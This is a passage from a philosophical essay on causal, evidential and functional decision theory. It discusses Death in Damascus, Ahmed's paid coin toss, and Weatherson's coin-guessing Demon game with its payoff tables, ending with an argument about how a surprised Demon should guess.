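In a Nash equilibrium the players choose independently, so Death's chance of predicting correctly in the uneven game is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45, or one half. But in the original story Death is almost never wrong, and the puzzle depends on his reliability.

One way to reconcile the two is to say that Death predicts strategies. He is very good at telling whether someone will stay, leave, or mix evenly, but he can't tell how an even mixture will turn out. His excellent record comes from people who made up their minds. This is consistent, and it makes Death resemble the Demon in Weatherson's 2024 paper, who predicts Chooser's plan without knowing how the coin landed. But it adds a limit on Death's powers that Gibbard and Harper didn't mention. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* objects that this limit seems arbitrary, because getting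 from the odds to the act takes only a further random process, and Death can predict the odds but never the result of that process. The limit seems especially arbitrary if the process happens in Chooser's brain and Death is good at predicting brains.

An example from Gibbard helps explain where the half comes from. Two robots each jump on one foot, and one tries to match the other's foot while the other tries to avoid a match. Each can see the other's program, but they can't both predict each other in time, because then both would succeed, which is impossible. In the story, Death can predict Chooser but she can't predict him. In the game, they are equally good reasoners, so Death loses that advantage.

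Chooser's 45 depends on this too. In the game, 45 is what she should expect to get. In the deliberation table she also values each city at 45, but she still thinks that Death is 90 percent accurate, so she gives herself a 10 percent chance of survival. Subtracting the likely cost of the camel leaves her prospects worth about 5.6. A causal decision theorist can say that the 45s are for comparing the cities, not for forecasting what she will get, but then they can't also be the value of being undecided. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, likewise argues that Arntzenius and Wallace's defence of mixed decisions relies, in many cases, on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities. He tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

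Schwarz shows that this can leave Chooser with no stable option. In the even version, suppose that Death can foresee how indecision will end. An undecided Chooser is then certain to die, so indecision is worth 0 to her. But she doesn't know where she will end up, so she thinks the book is equally likely to name either city, and a firm decision for Damascus would have given her an even chance of surviving. Indecision is therefore unstable, and so is a firm decision. In a sharper version, Death is always right about people who are undecided and right 60 percent of the time about people who choose firmly. Schwarz is tempted to say that Chooser should then pick a city, ratifiable or not, and take her 40 percent chance of surviving. He isn't sure, and he considers whether every option is forbidden in such cases or whether decision theory gives no answer.

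Treating indecision as a mere state of belief doesn't fully solve the problem. Schwarz adds a sister of Death, who kills anyone who ends their deliberation unsure of what they will do. Gallow answers that indecision should not count as an option, because if it did, a deliberational theory would both require and forbid it. Schwarz agrees that it isn't an extra option, but thinks anyone who offers it as the solution has to take its bad consequences into account.

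Another of his cases adds a third city, Homs. The god Dionysos will probably predict correctly where Chooser goes, even if she is undecided. If he predicts Aleppo or Damascus, going to the predicted city is mildly unpleasant (−1), going to the other of those two is worth 0, and going to Homs means torture (−10). If he predicts Homs, he releases a poison gas that makes Aleppo and Damascus worth −25 and Homs worth −20. Going to Homs is ratifiable and going to either of the other cities is not. Schwarz thinks going to Homs is probably the only equilibrium, although it seems crazy. If we solve the case as a game in which Dionysos wants only to be right, Homs is still an equilibrium, but so is an even mixture of Aleppo and Damascus, which is worth −0.5. The second equilibrium exists only because Dionysos can't foresee in this game how the mixture turns out.

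### Paying for a coin

In his 2014 paper "Dicing with Death", Arif Ahmed objects to CDT with a case in which a merchant offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin and send Chooser to one city or the other. Death can predict whether she will accept but not how the coin will land. In the even version, with a fee of 1 and Death 90 percent accurate about people who choose for themselves, tossing the coin is worth 49. On CDT, each city is worth 50 if Chooser thinks Death is equally likely to be in either, so she refuses to pay. Yet nine in ten of those who refuse will die, compared with half of those who pay. On EDT, refusing is worth 10, so she pays.

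Schwarz replies in *Dicing with death* that the argument leaves out deliberation. If Chooser leans towards Damascus because it saves the fee, she should no longer think Death is equally likely to be in either city, and Aleppo becomes the better choice. She can't settle on Aleppo either. The only equilibrium seems to be one in which she is exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin.

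How good that is depends on whether Death can foresee how her indecision will end. If he can't, she already has the coin's even chance of survival and would be foolish to pay for it. If he can, she is sure to die if she stays undecided, and the coin is well worth its price. But a follower of CDT can't settle on the coin, because once she plans to toss it, she thinks that either city would give her the same chance for free. Ahmed's objection is strongest here. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, says that how causalists should respond to pure instability remains an open problem.

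In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) replace the causal comparison of acts with functional decision theory (FDT). A follower of FDT asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. Death's prediction also depends on that procedure, so if the procedure outputs "Aleppo", Death will probably be in Aleppo and she will have paid for a camel. She therefore stays in Damascus when travel costs 10, and she pays for Ahmed's coin, as a follower of EDT would. A causalist will object, as in Newcomb's problem, that the prediction has already been made. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* defends a version of FDT but acknowledges that the theory has few academic supporters. Weatherson thinks there are good independent arguments against such theories, especially in cases where we know that a generally reliable predictor has made a mistake.

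## The coin-guessing game, where two options are stable

In Death in Damascus, Chooser can't settle on either city. In the game that Weatherson built for *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, she could settle on either of two options, and the problem is which to choose. He uses the game against a well-known argument for EDT, that its followers end up richer. It has three stages:

1. A fair coin lands heads or tails, and Chooser sees the result but the Demon doesn't.
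2. Chooser publicly announces "Up" or "Down".
3. The Demon guesses how the coin landed.

Before the game starts, the Demon predicts what Chooser will announce after heads and what she will announce after tails. It then uses this prediction and her actual announcement to make its guess. The payoffs are below, with Chooser's first.

| Coin | Chooser announces | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
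|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40, 1 | 400, 0 |
| Heads | Down | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40, 0 | 28, 1 |
| Tails | Down | 0, 0 | 44, 1 |

### What to announce after tails

If the coin lands heads, Up gives Chooser at least 40 and Down gives her nothing, so she announces Up under any decision theory, and the Demon can predict this. If it lands tails, her payoff depends on what the Demon predicted she would announce after tails.

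Suppose the Demon predicted Up. If Chooser announces Up, the Demon learns nothing about the coin, because it expected Up however the coin landed. It guesses by tossing a coin of its own, and Chooser gets 40 or 28, an average of 34. If she announces Down, which the Demon didn't expect, Weatherson stipulates that it again guesses by tossing a coin, so she gets 0 or 44, an average of 22.

Now suppose it predicted Down after tails. It will then treat Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails. Announcing Up fools it and yields 40, while announcing Down yields 44.

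| Payoff to Chooser after tails | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser announces Up | 34 | 40 |
| Chooser announces Down | 22 | 44 |

Both options are ratifiable if the Demon is reliable, because Up is worth more than Down if the Demon predicted Up (34 against 22), and Down is worth more than Up if it predicted Down (44 against 40). If *q* is the probability that the Demon predicted Up, then Up is worth 40 − 6*q* and Down is worth 44 − 22*q*, so Up is better when *q* is above one quarter.

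This table, treated as a game by itself, would also have a mixed equilibrium, with *q* at one quarter. The full game has no such equilibrium. If the Demon expected Chooser to announce Up a quarter of the time after tails, then on hearing "Up" it would think heads was four times as likely as tails and would always guess heads. After tails, Chooser would then get 40 from Up and 44 from Down, and so would have no reason to mix.

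### Four causal answers

A follower of EDT announces Down, because 44 is more than 34. Down has the higher evidential value whenever the Demon is right more than about 64 percent of the time. Causal decision theorists can't appeal to dominance here, and Weatherson finds four different answers among them.

- Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson compare what each option pays when the Demon has predicted it, as EDT does, and so they choose Down.
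- Ralph Wedgwood, Dmitri Gallow, Abelard Podgorski and David Barnett in effect add up each row. Up totals 74 and Down totals 66, so they choose Up.
- Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either option.
- James Joyce makes the answer depend on how likely Chooser thinks each option is when she starts to deliberate.

Adding up rows is a shortcut for the rule that Gallow applied to Death in Damascus. Announcing Up is better news because it suggests that Up beats Down by 12 (34 against 22), while announcing Down suggests that Down beats Up by only 4. Podgorski presents his version in *Tournament Decision Theory* as a way to keep the appeal of the causal view while avoiding the most worrying objections to it.

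On Joyce's account, deliberation moves Chooser towards a tie in Death in Damascus, but away from one here. If she starts out thinking the Demon is equally likely to have predicted either option, Up is worth 37 and Down 33. She then becomes more confident that she will announce Up, which makes Up look better still. If she starts with *q* below one quarter, she ends up at Down. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* uses the same kind of dependence between choices and values to defend CDT against an objection about deterministic laws.

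Ratificationism needs a further rule here, and Schwarz considers two that could work. Under the first, Chooser takes the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility by her current beliefs, so the verdict depends on *q*. Under the second, she takes the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility given that she chooses it, which is Down. Weatherson doesn't say in the paper which option is right, and he uses Gallow's theory for comparison without endorsing it.

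Because of this disagreement, Weatherson treats CDT as a family of theories, and he thinks the views of all nine philosophers have an equal claim to the name. He acknowledges that some people reserve the term for one view, and Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* refers to an "orthodox" causal decision theory. His contrast with EDT is also less sharp than it sounds, since some philosophers have tried to reconcile EDT with two-boxing. But the game shows that we need to say which causal theory we mean when we ask whether EDT makes people richer than CDT.

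### "Why ain'cha rich?"

David Lewis called a taunt that one-boxers aimed at two-boxers "Why ain'cha rich?" Weatherson quotes a version by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that everyone can see that one-boxers make more on average in Newcomb's problem, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse. They conclude that it is rational to take one box.

Causal decision theorists usually reply that one-boxers had better opportunities. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, illustrates this with an observer who puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed person who takes one box every month will get far richer than a green-eyed person who takes both. She still leaves $1,000 behind each time, and nobody would attribute her wealth to good decisions. Ahmed argues that anyone who uses this defence must also say that people have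 certain opportunities in Frankfurt cases, in which someone acts for their own reasons but a hidden manipulator would have made them do the same thing anyway. Many philosophers deny that such a person could have done otherwise.

Weatherson instead uses the argument against EDT. A follower of EDT announces Up after heads and Down after tails, so the Demon always works out how the coin landed. A follower of Gallow's theory always announces Up, so the Demon has to toss a coin.

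| Average payoff | After heads | After tails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of EDT | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Follower of Gallow's theory | 220 | 34 | 127 |

If doing better on average showed that a theory was right, this game would favor Gallow's theory and Newcomb's problem would favor EDT. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also denies that evidentialists' winnings in Newcomb problems show that their theory is right, arguing that their success doesn't generalize.

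The table also shows that Gallow's follower does worse than EDT's after tails, the only case where the two theories disagree, and makes up for it after heads, when both followers announce Up. Weatherson illustrates this by replacing the 400 with a variable, *x*. Gallow's follower then averages (108 + *x*)/4, while EDT's follower still averages 42, so the two are equal when *x* is 60. If *x* is 50, Gallow's follower averages only 39.5, yet neither theory's recommendations change as long as *x* is positive. The ranking therefore depends on a payoff that is irrelevant to the choice on which the theories differ.

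An evidentialist could object that we should compare people who know what Chooser knows when she decides. Among people who have seen tails, those who announce Down average 44 and those who announce Up average 34, so EDT does better. But an option's average return among people with the same evidence is just its expected value according to EDT. Wells argues that arguments from expected returns in general have this problem, because assuming that rational people maximize that number assumes what the causalist denies. The evidentialist can avoid the circularity by averaging over the whole game, but then the 127 counts against her.

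Weatherson's reply is limited to theories that are consequentialist in Peter Hammond's sense, which roughly means that what they recommend at a given stage depends only on what can still happen from there. Followers of some other theories choose the plan or decision procedure that it would be best to have from the beginning, so they would take *x* into account. With an accurate Demon, always announcing Up averages 127, Up after heads and Down after tails averages 42, the reverse averages 14, and always announcing Down averages 11. Someone choosing among these plans would always announce Up, but would switch to Up after heads and Down after tails if *x* fell below 60.

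Weatherson says that nothing in his paper stops defenders of such theories from asking why others aren't rich. They can ask evidentialists as well as causalists. In Schwarz's example, a version of Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, followers of CDT and EDT generally find one box empty. Followers of functional decision theory take only one box, and generally find a million in it.

### Wells's earlier case

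Wells had already described a game in which evidentialists do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. Chooser can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A reliable predictor has predicted which she will do and set a light. The light is on if the box contains the check and the prediction was that she would take it for free. It is off if the box contains the invoice and the prediction was that she would pay. In the other two cases, a second coin toss determines whether it is on. Chooser can look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

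Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If Chooser buys, the predictor foresaw it, and in that case the light is on only if the box contains the check. On EDT, buying is therefore worth $3,000 for certain. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a check is only two thirds. The same reasoning with the light off gives the second column.

| Value on EDT, in dollars | Light on | Light off |
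|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | 3,000 | −3,667 |
| Take it for free | 2,667 | −4,000 |

A follower of EDT who looks at the light will buy the box whatever she sees. Before looking, she expects to lose $2,000 if she buys the box and to gain $1,000 if she takes it for free. She therefore pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free because that is $3,000 better than buying it whatever it contains, and gains $1,000 on average.

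Wells is less sceptical than Weatherson about arguments from wealth. He thinks this one is sound because a fair coin determines the box's contents, so everyone has the same opportunities, and he rejects EDT because of it. He considers the reply that evidentialists lose only because they can't commit in advance to taking the box for free. But causalists can't commit in advance either, and still do better.

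Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described a decision problem in which his claim is true. He extracts four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. He also offers his own case, in which causalists have the same opportunities as evidentialists and end up poorer. According to Weatherson, Ahmed's complaint is that the two people start with different evidence. One knows she will use EDT at the second stage and the other knows she will use CDT, so they face different prospects when they decide whether to pay the fee.

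Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem. The causalist expects the opaque box to be empty, and the evidentialist expects it to be full. If a difference in beliefs about one's own choice makes the comparison unfair, the argument from wealth fails in the case that inspired it. This seems right, and Ahmed still needs to explain why beliefs about a later choice matter more than beliefs about a present one.

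Weatherson adds that his own game avoids the complaint, because everyone would announce Up after heads, everyone knows this, and people who see tails have the same beliefs whichever theory they follow. The claim about beliefs is too strong. After tails, an evidentialist who knows what she will do expects that the Demon predicted Down, while Gallow's follower expects that it predicted Up. Their opportunities also differ after heads, when one faces a Demon that will guess correctly and the other faces a Demon that has to toss a coin. By Wells's standard, then, the game couldn't support a sound argument against EDT, but Weatherson doesn't need it to, because he is criticizing the form of argument.

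### The surprised Demon

Up's stability depends on the 22 in the tails table, the payoff for Down when the Demon expected Up. Weatherson gets this number by stipulating that a surprised Demon tosses a coin. In a footnote to the accepted manuscript (published in *Analysis* in 2024), he writes that In-Koo Cho and David Kreps can sometimes say something substantive about what a surprised player will do. He adds that his game isn't one of those cases, but it appears to be.

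In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), Cho and Kreps eliminate unintuitive equilibria by restricting what players may believe after an unexpected message. Their best-known test is the intuitive criterion, which a teaching handout, *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), states in two parts. Applied to this game, the equilibrium in which Chooser always announces Up fails if both of the following are true:

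- Chooser would gain by announcing Down after one result of the coin, if the Demon then believed that the coin had landed that way.
- She could not gain by announcing Down after the other result, whatever the Demon believed.

After tails, Chooser gets 34 in this equilibrium but would get 44 from Down if the Demon believed that the coin had landed tails. After heads, she gets 220 on average from Up and nothing from Down. So the equilibrium fails the test. We don't need the full criterion, parts of which economists dispute, because Down after heads is worse than Up whatever the Demon guesses. The Demon only has to assume that Chooser won't give up at least 40 by choosing Down after heads.

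A Demon that reasons this way will guess tails whenever it hears "Down". Down then pays 44 after tails whatever the Demon predicted, and Up pays at most 40. Down is dominant, Up is no longer ratifiable, and all four families of causal theory agree with EDT. Nobody gets the 400, so it makes no difference, and everyone averages 42.

Weatherson's description of the game supports this inference, since he says it is common knowledge that Chooser would announce Up after heads. If the Demon still knows this when it hears "Down", it can deduce that the coin landed tails. Weatherson could reply that this is no longer common knowledge after an unexpected "Down". The Demon predicted that Chooser would always announce Up, and since it was wrong, perhaps it should treat the three other plans as equally likely. "Down" would then be no evidence about the coin. But in two of those plans, Chooser announces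 Down after heads, and it would be strange to consider either as likely as the plan that EDT recommends.

The Demon might instead suspect that it has misheard. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list noisy signals among the alternatives to the intuitive criterion, because with noise no message is completely unexpected. If Chooser always announces Up and the Demon occasionally hears "Down", the mistake is equally likely after heads and after tails, so the Demon could reasonably toss a coin to decide its guess. This works for a Demon that can't mispredict. Weatherson prefers a Demon with a small chance of error, which should allow that it may have heard correctly and that Chooser may have planned to announce Down after tails. Tails is then slightly more likely than heads, so the Demon, which only wants to be right, should guess tails whenever it hears "Down".

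We could build a machine that tosses a coin when surprised. The 22 would then be correct and the original comparison between 42 and 127 would hold, but the machine would no longer reason like the rational player Weatherson says he intends.

The game works better with a small change to the payoffs. Suppose that fooling the Demon by announcing Up after tails is worth 50 instead of 40, and that the Demon guesses tails when surprised.

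| Payoff to Chooser after tails | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser announces Up | 39 | 50 |
| Chooser announces Down | 44 | 44 |

Neither option is now ratifiable, so this is an unstable problem like Death in Damascus. With a highly reliable Demon, EDT still recommends Down, by 44 to 39. Gallow's theory still recommends Up, because Up's row totals 89 and Down's totals 88. The evidentialist averages 42 and the follower of Gallow's theory averages 129.5, so Weatherson can still make his case against arguments from wealth when the Demon draws the obvious conclusion from "Down".
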